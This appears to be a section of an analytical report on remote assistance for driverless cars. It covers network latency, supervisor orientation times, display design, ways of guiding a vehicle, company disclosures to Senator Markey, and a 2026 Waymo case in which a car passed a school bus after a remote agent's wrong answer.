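An assistant who tells the ADS which lane the cones close makes one decision, and the ADS steers using its own sensors. Delay does not make the assistant overcorrect, because the assistant is not steering, but the answer must still be true when the car uses it. The cones will probably be in the same place a minute later, so a delay of half a second hardly matters. An answer about whether to pull out ahead of an approaching van may be wrong after one second, however fast the network is.

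A single limit in milliseconds can't cover all remote assistance. A useful limit would depend on what the system is asking and apply to the whole time since the supervisor saw the relevant part of the scene. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established what latency is dangerous for remote assistance, although it treats the differences between companies as a serious risk.

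The driving experiments do apply to Tesla's last-resort remote driving. At its maximum speed of 10 mph, the car moves about 1.3 metres during a 300 ms round trip. The parking results suggest that people can manage such delays at very low speeds. However, 10 mph is nearly four times as fast as those participants parked, and close to the speed at which they had trouble with the pylons.

### What the companies disclosed in 2026

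Companies gave some of these figures in their letters to Senator Markey and others in later correspondence with his staff.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms for US centres, 250 ms for those abroad (medians) | Not given | Sending information between agent and car |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms | Vehicle to its centre in Michigan |
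| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given | Direction not stated |
| Motional | 300 ms to the supervisor, 80 ms to the vehicle | Not given | Each direction separately |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms | Direction not stated |
| Aurora | Not given | Not given | |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given | |

Readers cannot use the table to rank the companies because the figures may measure different parts of the delay. Motional's 300 ms might include compressing and displaying the video, while May Mobility's 100 ms might cover only the network. A median also does not show how long the slower half of delays are. May Mobility looks worse than Waymo because it published a worst-case figure and Waymo did not.

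Tesla's silence matters more than Aurora's because Tesla allows remote driving and Aurora does not. Answering the senator's question for Aurora, Interiano said that a truck's safety should not be affected if nobody responds at all. That answer is relevant, but it does not include a response time.

Waymo argues in its letter that the route through the network affects delay far more than physical distance does, and points out that its American centres are over 1,000 miles apart yet have the same delay. Senator Markey's office replies that the longer delay for overseas agents undermines this argument. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the roughly 11,000 kilometres from San Francisco to Manila take at least 55 ms. That is about half of the extra 100 ms, so a better network route could remove at most the other half.

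The senator also asked how long it takes from a request until a human begins to help, but none of the published replies gives this time. Waymo's figures of 150 and 250 ms exclude the time to assign and answer a request, and the company said only that the total averages "a matter of seconds".

The average response time can be low even when some waits are very long. If 99 answers take five seconds each and one takes six minutes, the average is still under nine seconds. A company could show how common long waits are by publishing the time within which it answers 50, 95 and 99 per cent of requests, with waiting time reported separately from the time the agent spends on the scene. Markey (2026) asked the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, to investigate remote assistance, partly because latency standards vary between companies. NHTSA could sensibly request comparable figures of this kind.

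### When the advice is out of date

Markey's office worries that a slow connection could lead a supervisor to give advice about a scene that has already changed. It suggests this as one possible explanation for why a Waymo car followed incorrect advice and passed a stopped school bus, but offers no evidence that delay was involved.

The companies again answer that the ADS checks advice before acting on it. Zoox says in its letter that the car will not follow guidance that conflicts with reality, even if the supervisor's pictures are out of date, and Motional says its cars evaluate their surroundings as they carry out a manoeuvre.

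This works well when the ADS can detect the change, like the cyclist in Waymo's example, but less well when the supervisor supplied information the ADS could not work out itself. For example, a car that cannot interpret a worker's hand signals might ask whether it may go. The supervisor sees the worker wave it through and answers yes. Two seconds later the worker holds up a palm. The path is still clear, so the check may find nothing wrong and let the car act on a signal that no longer applies.

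Advice about how to interpret people should therefore expire sooner than advice about where objects are. It would also help if the car watched for changes in whatever it had asked about. A car that can't interpret a worker's gesture may still be able to detect that the worker's arm has moved, and could then ask again.

### Ways to reduce or allow for delay

**Time stamps** show how long the delay is, but do not shorten it. If each frame carries the time it was taken, and the clocks in the car and the centre agree, the screen can show the picture's age and warn the supervisor when the stream has frozen. Neumeier's simulator displayed the current delay in coloured bands, on the reasoning that real remote drivers would usually have this information. For an assistant, a warning that appears only when the picture is older than, say, one second would probably be less distracting than a constantly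 changing number.

Time stamps also make it possible to give advice an **expiry time**. In its letter, May Mobility mentions controls that stop its cars from carrying out expired commands, but it lists them under cybersecurity and does not say how long a command lasts. The clock should start from the frame that was on the screen when the supervisor began to draw the path. In the earlier example, the supervisor's last look at the road was 6.7 seconds old when the car pulled out, but a clock that started when the supervisor sent the answer would have counted only 1.5 of those seconds. Some good answers will expire and the supervisor will have to look again, so a short limit makes sense for "you can go now" but would only waste time for "the left lane is closed".

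**Predictive displays** estimate where things are now and draw the estimate over the delayed picture. Neumeier cites work showing that they can help remote drivers. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) describes a related approach that guides the vehicle along a predicted path. Its nine participants had no experience of driving with a delay, and the researchers counted a run only if the average speed was at least 18 km/h. That rule makes the methods easier to compare because participants can't compensate for the delay by driving very slowly, but real remote drivers could do so and often should. Software can predict the vehicle's own movement fairly well from the commands, but not whether the worker is about to step back into the lane, and a supervisor may trust a neatly drawn prediction too much. Predictive displays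 offer very little when a stationary car requests help with cones.

**Lowering video quality** reduces delay when the connection cannot carry the full stream and frames are queuing. It saves little when most of the delay comes from the camera, the compression and the screen, as in Modena. It can also hide details and so slow the supervisor down. In a survey by Neumeier, 70 people rated short clips from ten driving scenes at different qualities. They considered at least one version good enough to drive by for eight of the scenes, with an estimated minimum bitrate between 280 and 832 kbit/s. For the other two, in rain and poor light, they considered even the best version inadequate.

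Neumeier also tried keeping the lane and important objects sharp while blurring everything else. The more accurate of two programs for detecting those objects took 325 ms per frame, longer than many of the delays in the companies' letters. The faster one took 19 ms but was much less accurate. In remote assistance, this method might also blur the object that led to the request, because a car often asks for help when its software has misinterpreted or missed something.

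Slowing the vehicle down is simpler and works for remote driving at any delay. At half the speed, the car covers half the distance before a command takes effect. Neumeier developed an algorithm that recommends a lower speed as latency rises and accounts for braking distance, curves and the gap to the vehicle ahead. Drivers in the simulator also slowed down without being told to.

**Stopping on a poor connection** is the last resort. Motional's cars head for a safe position if they lose the connection while getting help. Waymo tells agents to escalate when latency becomes significant, and its cars look for a place to pull over if they can't keep a stable connection. Tesla checks the connection's quality before it lets a remote operator drive. None of the letters gives a latency limit in milliseconds.

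In Modena, Cauchi and colleagues found that 5G delivered nearly all the data on most of the route, but delivery often dropped to about 90 per cent between tall buildings and at complex intersections. A strict limit that stopped the car at every drop would often stop it in the middle of an intersection. A second connection can cover some of these gaps, and the Modena test sent every piece of video over both 5G and short-range radio at once. If a car has already stopped to ask about cones when the connection becomes poor, it can stay where it is and refuse new advice until the picture is current again.

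## Helping the supervisor understand the scene after connecting

With a good connection, the supervisor sees live video from a car that has stopped for some reason, on a street they have probably never seen. How long they need to understand the scene depends on the street, what the company puts on the screen, and what the supervisor was doing just before.

### Working out what is going on

A supervisor who connects to the car at the cones needs to know where it is and which way it faces, because "the left lane" means little until they know which road they are looking along. This is hard to judge from video. *Human-centered design and evaluation of a workplace for the remote assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people who saw a place only through a video feed did poorly at keeping their bearings and identifying objects.

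The supervisor also has to identify the other road users and the rules they are following. The usual rules may not apply at roadworks, where a worker with a stop sign overrides the lane markings. A clearly visible sign may also apply to a parallel road instead.

Then the supervisor has to work out why the car stopped. People can usually guess why a human driver stopped, but an ADS can stop for a reflection in a puddle, and a supervisor looking for an ordinary reason won't find one. Finally, the supervisor has to predict what will move, which takes at least a few seconds of watching because a single frame doesn't show speed.

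Mutzenich and colleagues concluded that people combine comprehension and prediction as they go, instead of finishing one level of awareness before starting the next. In their experiment, ten people described driving scenes aloud. The scenes were eight clips from a 32-minute drive on motorways, A roads, country lanes and residential streets. The viewers talked about the road layout, other vehicles, pedestrians, hazards and the driver's next move. Their answers came to more than 8,000 words and mixed what was happening with what could happen next.

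Only ten people took part, and each heard a sample description first because people in a trial run had been unsure what to say. A human was driving in every clip, so the viewers didn't have to work out why an automated car had asked for help. The list of things they talked about therefore leaves out that part of the supervisor's job.

The table applies these needs to the car at the cones.

| What the supervisor needs to know | Where to find it | How it can mislead |
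|---|---|---|
| Which road the car is on, and which way it faces | A map with the car's heading, matched against the front camera | The map may show the lanes as they were before the roadworks |
| Which rules apply | Cones, temporary signs and the worker's stop sign in the live picture | A sign may belong to another road |
| Who and what is nearby | Cameras on all sides, and the objects the ADS has detected | The ADS may have missed or misidentified something |
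| Why the car stopped | The reason given in the request | The ADS may have stopped for something that isn't there |
| What happened before | A short log of events, or a replay | The log leaves out whatever the ADS did not notice |
| What will move next | Several seconds of live video, and outside sound | A van that looks parked may be waiting to pull out |

### How long orientation takes

Mutzenich's doctoral thesis, *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (2022), includes her earlier review of the field and collects times from several studies, most of them on drivers inside partly automated cars.

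| Person | What they had to do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Driver on a real road | Take back control from the automation | About 3 s |
| Driver who had been using a tablet | Take back control | 5 to 8 s |
| Driver | Become aware of a hidden or developing hazard | About 8 s |
| Driver in a simulated scenario | Feel safe enough to take over | About 12 s |
| Viewer of a traffic video | Reproduce the layout of the traffic | 7 to 20 s |
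| Viewer of a traffic video | Judge the relative speeds of the other cars | 20 s or more |
| Remote operator of an off-road vehicle | Understand the problem, with its cause stated | About 29 s |
| Remote operator of an off-road vehicle | Understand the problem, with no cause stated | About 162 s |

The two rows about traffic videos come from a 2017 study by Lu, Coster and de Winter. They showed people videos of different lengths of a three-lane road, then asked them to reconstruct where the other cars had been. People needed less time to place the cars than to judge their speeds. This makes sense because a viewer can see a car's position in one frame but has to compare several to judge its speed.

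A driver who looks away from the road still feels the car slow down and knows what sort of road it is on. A remote supervisor has neither the physical cues nor knowledge of the trip so far, and Mutzenich argues that they will therefore take longer to understand the scene. Also, the shortest times in the table measure how quickly drivers took control, which they can do before they understand much of the scene.

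Lu and colleagues' viewers were more like supervisors, because each video opened on traffic they had not seen before. Their times are probably the best guide among the studies of ordinary traffic. They may still be too short for roadworks, because roadworks are less orderly than a three-lane road and the viewers didn't have to decide what a car should do. On the other hand, a supervisor who only has to say which lane the cones close may not need to know how fast other vehicles are moving.

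The longest times come from field trials of partly autonomous vehicles on rough ground, which Scholtz and colleagues reported in 2004. When a vehicle could report that its plan had failed, for example because the ground was too bumpy for the chosen path, operators understood the situation in about 29 seconds. When it asked for help without giving a cause, they took 133 seconds longer. This supports including a reason in the request, though probably less strongly than it appears to, because a vehicle that can't identify its own problem may well have a harder one. Some of the extra time may therefore have nothing to do with the missing explanation.

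### A test with 34 engineers

German law requires a technical supervisor to hold a qualification in one of several engineering fields. Schrank and colleagues recruited only people who met this requirement. They analysed data from 34 participants, after technical faults spoiled the data from seven others. The participants were 23 to 31 years old, and all but four were men. Each participant sat at seven screens. Three showed video from the vehicle, three showed its technical condition, the list of requests and a map, and participants entered their answers on the seventh, a touchscreen at the bottom.

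Participants dealt with three simulated scenes:

- The ADS stopped for an obstacle that was really a puddle reflecting the buildings beside the road. The participant checked the video and cleared the vehicle to continue.
- A parked vehicle blocked the lane. The participant set a series of points on a map to lead the automated vehicle around it, through the oncoming lane.
- The road was closed. The participant chose one of several alternative routes.

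In the puddle scenario, the participant needs all three levels of situation awareness, even though they answer with one click. They have to notice the buildings and the puddle, realise that the building in the road is a reflection, and conclude that nothing will be in the vehicle's way.

Schrank and colleagues sometimes added a memory task to imitate other work competing for attention. Participants heard a digit every five seconds and said whether it matched the previous digit or, in the harder version, the digit before that. This table gives averages over the three scenes.

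| Memory task | Time to accept the request | Time from accepting to resolving it | Self-rated awareness (−5 to 13) | Workload (1 to 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 s | 43.5 s | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| Easier | 6.2 s | 40.6 s | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| Harder | 6.1 s | 47.4 s | 6.0 | 10.3 |

Schrank and colleagues conclude that participants gained sufficient awareness and resolved the scenes quickly, even under extra load. The awareness ratings look good, but participants rated themselves, and the other measures of how they handled the scenes recorded only time. Someone who cleared the puddle without really looking at it would have done well on both. The awareness score also falls when people say that a situation demands more attention, so the memory task could have lowered the score without reducing anyone's understanding of the scene.

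The resolution times probably also understate how much the memory task slowed participants. Everyone did the scenes without the memory task first, so they had more practice by the time they had to remember digits. This would help explain why they resolved the scenes faster with the easier memory task than with none. The harder task slowed them significantly compared with the easier one, but not compared with no task.

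This favourable result is compatible with the slow orientation in other studies. Before the measured trials, an experimenter led participants through all three scenes and explained each step. They then encountered each scene three more times. The request named the problem and the interface suggested an action such as "Give Clearance", so participants never had to search for a cause. That search is presumably what took the robot operators so long.

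Even so, with no memory task, the puddle took 33 seconds on average, the road closure 46 and the parked vehicle 51. The earlier cones example allowed only 20 seconds for understanding the scene and entering an answer. The comparison is a little unfair, because these measured times also depended on how long each simulated scene ran and how many steps the answer needed. Still, 20 seconds seems optimistic for any answer that takes more than a click.

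The study is good evidence that qualified people with a clear interface can handle routine requests while doing something else. It can't show how they would handle a situation they hadn't seen before, such as a worker waving a flag at the car. Schrank and colleagues leave new and complex scenes to future research. They are also cautious about giving supervisors more to do, and suggest that someone else should talk to the passengers.

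### Coming from another vehicle

On a busy shift, a supervisor may open a request seconds after finishing with another car. Research on interruptions suggests that goals from the previous car will interfere with the new task. In *Memory for Goals* (2002), Altmann and Trafton propose that each goal in memory has a level of activation, which rises when the person uses the goal and fades when they don't. People act on whichever goal is most active. Because old goals fade gradually, it takes time to strengthen a new one until it is more active than they are. An interrupted goal becomes harder to recover as it fades, but a visible cue that the person associates with it can bring it back.

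Altmann and Trafton tested their model mainly on people solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move discs between pegs, so applying it to driverless cars is an inference, though a fairly natural one. Suppose a supervisor has just told car 187 that its right lane is closed, then opens a request from car 214, where cones close the left lane. For the first few seconds, the old answer may come to mind more easily than the new one, especially because the two scenes look alike. Removing every trace of car 187 from the screen and showing the new street name in large letters should help.

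A different precaution is needed if the supervisor hasn't finished with car 187, perhaps because it is still waiting for a bus to clear. They will start to forget what they were trying to do for it while they deal with car 214, and a note in the corner such as "187: has the bus gone?" helps them remember. Better still, the company could hold back the second request until the first car has moved off, or give it to someone else.

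The Scania participants found it natural to switch between trucks, but they kept an overview of the same ten trucks throughout, which a supervisor in a pool cannot do. Mutzenich cites studies of remotely operated machines in which operators stopped all other work for up to 30 per cent of their time to gain or regain awareness.

A supervisor could catch up by watching a replay of the last half-minute or by reading a log of what changed. St. John, Smallman and Manes tested both approaches in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (2005), in which people monitored a simulated airspace and had to catch up after interruptions. Replay helped little. A tool that automatically detected and listed changes worked much better.

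One likely reason is that people watching a replay still have to pick out each change from everything that stayed the same, and they can miss it as easily as they would have live. The real situation also keeps changing while they watch. A supervisor needs 15 seconds to watch 30 seconds of video at double speed, which is the whole orientation time in the earlier example. A 20-word log takes about five seconds to read.

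But an ADS can log only what it detects, whereas a computer that simulates an airspace can log every change in it. If three cars ahead all turned off because their drivers saw something, the log may not mention the turns, but a replay would show them. The best combination seems to be a short log for every request and a replay for cases where the log doesn't explain the stop. The replay could start about ten seconds before the car stopped, so that the supervisor doesn't have to search for the right moment.

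### Cameras, maps and sound

Extra camera views show a supervisor more of the scene but also give them more to monitor. Mutzenich tested this online with 94 people, who watched 16 clips of real driving. Some clips had a rear view inset at the top left, about 30 per cent of the size of the main picture, and some had sound. After each clip, viewers answered three questions, one for each level of awareness, such as what colour the traffic lights were or which way the car would go next. One analysis counted an answer as correct only if the viewer was also highly confident in it.

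People showed worse awareness with the rear view than without it. The inset didn't cover anything important in the main picture, so it probably did harm by drawing attention away. However, Mutzenich had left out questions that only the rear view could answer, because viewers without it would have had no chance. The experiment could therefore detect the harm from the extra view but not its benefit. A supervisor deciding whether the car can reverse away from the cones needs to see behind it. It therefore seems sensible to make the rear view available when a decision depends on it and keep it out of the way otherwise.

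**Virtual reality.** In another of Mutzenich's experiments, 52 people watched 360-degree driving videos as if they were remote assistants and pressed a button to choose what the vehicle should do. They were faster and more accurate with a headset than with a screen. But screen users had to look around with a mouse, while headset users turned their heads. The mouse may explain more of the difference than the screen does, and a desk with fixed side and rear views might work as well as the headset. A headset also takes several seconds to put on, so an on-call supervisor would lose the gain in speed unless they also wore it between requests.

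In a much smaller study in the thesis, five operators moved pallets remotely in a real warehouse, using either a flat or a curved monitor. Mutzenich considers being able to add and vary camera views a strength of remote work. But an interface can easily block those views, as happened in this study when a pop-up message covered the camera view of the forks.

**Information requirements.** Wolf and Diermeyer's experts rated each kind of information separately for each stage of a request, on a scale where 1 means "nice to have" and 2 means "necessary". The four who considered remote assistance wanted more help from the software during the assistance than at the handover.

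| Information | At the handover | While assisting |
|---|---|---|
| Camera picture | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Outside sound | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Vehicle's predicted path | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| Highlighted obstacles | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Predicted positions of other road users | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Data from other sensors, such as laser scans | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Highlighted road users | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The four experts' ratings support starting with a fairly plain picture and adding to it. If one expert changed a rating by one point, the average would move by 0.25, so the small differences mean nothing. The larger differences are worth taking seriously as professional opinion, but the study did not test whether people understood an actual scene better with each item than without it.

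Wolf and Diermeyer then had 36 people guide a car along about 50 metres of street by clicking on photographs. They tested one display that always showed everything and another that showed less while the car drove itself. The average time fell from 76.7 seconds with the full display to 64.8 with the changing one. But everyone used the full display first, on the same street, so they may have been faster the second time because they had learned the task. The test doesn't show that a simpler display speeds up orientation. A third of the participants saw no difference between the displays, though four complained of too much information for the task.

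The same people rated outside sound 0.64 on average and a map 1.14, while the experts rated them 1.50 and 1.75. They had been clicking through still photographs with no sound and no route to plan, so the experts' ratings are probably the better guide. Mutzenich's experiment can't show how useful sound is, because none of her questions depended on hearing anything. Sound would most obviously help with sirens, since an assistant may hear an ambulance before any camera can show it.

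A map is most useful for locating the car and planning a detour, and least useful for understanding what is directly ahead. At the cones, the map only needs to show the supervisor which way the car faces and where the next junction is. If it opens on the whole city, the supervisor has to zoom in first, which wastes time on every request.

### When the display repeats the ADS's mistake

Motional and Zoox show their remote staff several video streams next to a drawn model of the surroundings, which includes the road layout and the detected objects. The model is much easier to read than video because it replaces a street full of parked cars, shop signs and shadows with a dozen simple shapes. The supervisor can see at a glance what the ADS is reacting to.

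Everything in the model comes from the software that needed help. If the ADS mistakes a reflection in a puddle for an obstacle, the model shows an obstacle. A supervisor who sees only the model would send the vehicle around it or leave it waiting, but a glance at the video would show the puddle. In the British Move_UK trials, an automated vehicle stopped for a cloud of exhaust smoke that it had mistaken for a solid object.

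Missing objects are more dangerous than invented ones. If the ADS hasn't detected the worker beyond the cones, the model shows an empty lane, which in a tidy drawing looks like evidence that the way is clear. The Move_UK project also found that the chance of detecting some road signs was below 80 per cent, mostly because of their position or because plants or street furniture hid them. Those trials date from about 2018, and current systems are surely much better. But requests come disproportionately from places where the software is doing badly, so its average accuracy is a poor guide to how far a supervisor should trust the model.

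A supervisor can catch the ADS's mistakes only to the extent that the supervisor's own mistakes are independent of them. Suppose the ADS misses a worker in 10 of every 1,000 scenes like this one, and a supervisor who studies the video misses the worker in one of every 10. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the worker in one scene per 1,000. If the supervisor sees only the ADS's drawn model, which leaves out any worker the ADS missed, both will miss the worker in all 10.

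Drawing the detected objects on top of the video is a compromise, with a smaller version of the same risk. Bright outlines draw attention to the objects the ADS has detected and away from any it has missed. If the outlines made the supervisor miss an unmarked worker three times in ten instead of once, the ADS and supervisor together would fail three times in 1,000. All these figures are invented, and none of the experiments above compared displays that contained the ADS's mistakes with displays that did not.

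Schrank and colleagues suggest adding visual aids to the video that direct attention to road users likely to interact with the vehicle. This would probably speed up orientation in most scenes, but it could make things worse in the few where the ADS has missed one of these road users. Showing the plain video for a few seconds first would keep much of the benefit while letting supervisors look for themselves before the aids appear.

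The model can also label objects "unknown" when the ADS can't identify them, instead of leaving them out, and shade areas that the sensors can't see, such as the space behind a parked lorry. The supervisor could then tell which lanes the sensors have checked and which they can't see. Shading does not help with a worker in full view whom the software has failed to detect, so the live video has to stay on the screen.

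### What to show in the first seconds

The evidence supports roughly this order for a question about how to interpret the scene. The times are untested suggestions.

| Time after connecting | What appears | Purpose | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Live front picture, with nothing drawn on it | Lets the supervisor look before the ADS directs their attention | Experts rate the picture as necessary; leaving it plain is inference |
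| At once | Reason for the request, in one line | Saves a search for the cause | Field trials with off-road vehicles, though harder problems may explain part of the difference |
| At once | Street name, and a small map with the car's heading | Gives the car's place and clears away the previous scene | Inference, partly from research on memory for goals |
| At once | Outside sound | Reveals sirens and shouts from outside the picture | Expert ratings only |
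| After about 2 seconds | Log of the last minute, in two or three lines | Replaces the history that the supervisor missed | An experiment on monitoring an airspace |
| After about 4 seconds | Outlines around detected objects, with unseen areas shaded | Shows what the ADS has and hasn't taken into account | Expert ratings favour outlines later; the exact delay is inference |
| When the answer depends on it | Side and rear views at full size | Shows traffic that the manoeuvre would affect | An experiment found a cost to a permanent rear view; the benefit is inference |
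| On demand | Replay, laser scans and trip details | Helps with stops that the log doesn't explain | The airspace experiment for replay; inference for the rest |
| After the supervisor has answered | The car's planned path | Keeps the plan from influencing how they read the scene | Inference from research on automation bias |

Some requests need a different order. If the supervisor only has to approve a path, the path must appear before they answer, but the plain picture can still come first. If a lorry is approaching a car stopped on a level crossing or a fast road, a four-second delay before the outlines appear is too long. A single key that shows everything at once would cover such cases, and would also suit a supervisor who dealt with the same roadworks an hour ago.

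## Giving advice, taking control and handing back

A supervisor who understands the scene still has to give the car input it can use. At the cones, they might answer a question, approve the car's plan, draw a path, give a command such as "progress slowly", or drive the car themselves. Each option generally requires more knowledge of what is happening right now than the one before it, and that knowledge goes out of date sooner.

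### From answering a question to driving

| Form of intervention | Example at the cones | What the supervisor has to know | How long it has to stay true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | "The left lane is closed" | What the cones mean | Until the car has passed them |
| Approve a plan | Accept the car's path through the right lane | Whether that path is legal and clear | Until the car has finished the path |
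| Draw a path | Place points around the cones | The same, plus how much room the car needs | Until the car has finished the path |
| Give a command | "Progress slowly" | What is directly ahead and about to move | A few seconds |
| Drive | Steer past the cones | All of this, continuously | Less than a second |

This order has exceptions. A supervisor can say with a single click whether a worker is waving the car on, but the answer requires as current a picture of the scene as any command does.

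Commands also vary a lot in how much awareness they need. One remote operator in *Guiding, not Driving* (Tener and Lanir, 2025) distinguished commands that the car carries out in its own time, such as "bypass from left", from commands that take effect at once, such as "progress slowly". A bypass command needs about as much awareness as approving a plan, because the ADS chooses the moment and the gap. An operator who repeatedly presses "progress slowly" at a busy junction chooses each moment to move, which is close to driving with buttons. The same operator saw a problem with drawn paths, which stay fixed while the traffic around them moves.

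### Comparing the controls

In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people guided simulated cars through 600 metres of road works, which they saw from above. They chose from up to three paths that the software suggested, placed points for the car to follow, or drew a path by dragging the mouse. Between one and four cars asked for help at once, and participants had two minutes to get them all through.

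Nick, Käppler and Deml, in *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, showed 18 people in Karlsruhe six recorded street scenes with an obstacle. Participants used a touch pen to draw a path or tap points, or they labelled the obstacle as "free", "static object" or "dynamic object" and let the car choose the path.

| Setting | What people did | Workload (lower is better) | Usability (higher is better) | Average time per request |
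|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road works | Chose a suggested path | 6.1 out of 20 | 82 out of 100 | Not given |
| Road works | Placed points | 8.0 | 65 | Not given |
| Road works | Drew a path with a mouse | 9.7 | 58 | Not given |
| Street scenes | Labelled the obstacle | 5.0 out of 21 | 4.9 out of 7 | 28 s |
| Street scenes | Drew a path with a pen | 6.9 | 5.3 | 34 s |
| Street scenes | Tapped points with a pen | 6.2 | 4.8 | 36 s |

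At the road works, people who drew paths left the most requests unresolved, and the gap widened when four cars needed help. Choosing a suggested path also kept the cars closest to the middle of their lanes. The number of inputs partly explains these differences. To get a car through without zooming out, a participant needed at least ten drawn paths or seven rounds of placing points, but only three choices from the suggestions.

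In the Karlsruhe study, the differences in time were not statistically significant, but labelling produced a lower workload than the other two methods. All participants saw the same six scenes three times and got faster as they went.

The studies had mixed results on whether drawing is better than placing points. The equipment may explain this, since drawing a smooth line is much easier with a pen than with a mouse. Across the studies, people found the work easier when the software handled more of the geometry.

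Neither study shows that easier methods are safer. At the road works, at least one suggested path was always good, so nobody had to notice a bad suggestion. The simulated car avoided collisions but otherwise followed any path it received, without checking whether it led out of the road works. Nick and colleagues report how long people took and how they felt about the task, but not whether people's labels and paths were right.

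That omission matters most for labelling, which took the least effort. Shi and colleagues warned that the ADS's collision avoidance may be unreliable in an area that a human has marked as drivable, so wrongly clicking "free" could do more harm than drawing a bad path.

The road-works paper also contradicts itself about satisfaction. Its abstract reports that people were less satisfied when they chose suggested paths, but that method had the best satisfaction score in its results, where lower is better. The paper seems to make a similar mistake when it claims that people were most satisfied with two requests at once. Their satisfaction score was worse with two requests than with one, and their workload rose from 5.5 to 7.8. These results give a company little reason to assign an assistant two cars at once.

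Tener and Lanir tested commands on a tablet with 14 people, who were shown three situations: police blocking the road, an obstacle in the lane and a junction with heavy traffic. Twelve had extensive experience operating ground vehicles remotely, many of them in the army, and the other two had developed such systems. The participants rated overall usability at 2.8 on a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), almost the same as the average of 21 earlier studies that used the same questionnaire. They rated the quality of the information at 3.5, somewhat worse than the average of 3.0.

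All but one participant considered commands a realistic way to guide a car. One of them guessed that commands would be enough in seven cases out of ten, and four preferred a steering wheel for the busy junction. Several wanted "progress slowly" to be clearer because they could not tell whether the car would move a fixed distance or creep forward and stop.

These are useful opinions from people who know the work, but the prototype consisted of 175 still screens. Participants could not judge the speed of other traffic, and the prototype rarely showed what would happen after a mistake. The study doesn't show whether operators resolve requests faster or more safely by giving commands than by driving. Tener and Lanir leave that question open, because an operator who has given a command still has to watch the car carry it out.

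### The school bus in Austin

In January 2026, a one-word answer led a driverless car to pass a school bus that was picking up children. The facts come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January, the bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, an undivided road with two through-lanes each way. The weather was clear and the road was dry. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

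A Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash.

The answer was wrong, but nobody has established why the agent gave it. The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, and its account does not include what was on the agent's screen, how long the agent looked at it or how the reply affected the software's decision.

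- **The agent misread the picture.** The bus was facing the car on the far side of the road, and its signals may have been small or unclear on the screen.
- **Other drivers misled the agent.** Four cars had passed the bus by the time the agent replied. Someone who saw them go by might have assumed that the signals were off.
- **The question was confusing.** It asked two things at once, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and "No" could answer either.
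- **The picture was out of date.** An ordinary delay of a fraction of a second would not explain the mistake, because the stop arms were out both when the car stopped and when it drove on. A video stream that had frozen before the bus put its signals on could explain it.

The local school district had reported several such incidents since the start of the school year, including one two days after this one that involved a bus on a special-needs route. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October 2025, and in December Waymo notified the agency of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles.

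According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the whole fleet had the update by November 2025. Because most of the incidents occurred after the remedy date, NHTSA opened a recall query several months after the recall to find out whether the remedy had worked and what caused the incidents.

If the car in Austin had the update, the update may have partly worked, since the car stopped when other drivers did not. The remote agent's answer then led the car to start moving again. Better recognition of school buses would not prevent this unless it also led the car to ask for help less often or to check the agent's answer. Neither agency has said how many of the other incidents involved a remote agent.

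### How often the vehicle would catch a wrong answer

The companies say that their vehicles reject unsafe advice, but they are describing how the systems should work. In their letters, May Mobility says that its automated driving system can reject, adjust or delay any suggestion, Motional says that its cars will not proceed if they detect an object in the planned path, and Nuro says that its software is designed to override risky inputs. Aurora, May Mobility and Motional don't say how often their vehicles reject advice, or how much bad advice the vehicles accept.

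A rough calculation shows why that second figure matters:

share of requests that fail = share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers the vehicle accepts

A request counts as a failure here if the vehicle acts on a wrong answer, even if this has no consequences. The figures in the table are invented, and the last column assumes, as before, that Waymo's fleet makes 3,000 requests an hour.

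| Wrong answers | Wrong answers the vehicle accepts | Requests that fail | Failures an hour (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.02% | 0.6 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 15 |

The agents are equally good in both rows, but the fleet in the second row has 25 times as many failures. A company might measure the 2 per cent honestly, by instructing its cars to drive into walls and parked lorries and counting how many do so. But agents' real mistakes will often concern scenes that the software could not interpret, because those are the scenes it asks about. The car's sensors will still detect a wall that an agent calls free space, but if an agent wrongly says that a school bus has its signals off, they will detect no obstacle, because the lane ahead is clear.

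The share of wrong answers that a vehicle accepts may also rise as the software improves. At Motional, static obstacles fell from about 90 per cent of remote interactions to about 6 per cent. Suppose wrong answers follow the same mix, and a vehicle accepts 2 per cent of those about static obstacles and 50 per cent of all others. The share it accepts would then rise from about 7 per cent to 47 per cent. The example probably exaggerates the change, since some of the other questions must also be easy to check, but it still suggests that a company should repeat its measurements whenever the mix of questions changes.

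Tener and Lanir propose that a human operator should be able to override a logical constraint but never a physical one. A car stuck behind an animal could cross a solid line with the operator's permission, but it should not drive into a wall even if the operator tells it to. The rule is sensible for these cases, but a school bus's stop arm is also a logical constraint, so the operator would have the final say even though the car has no good way to check the answer. Rules that protect people who may not be in view yet, such as children behind a bus, need stricter treatment than rules about painted lines.

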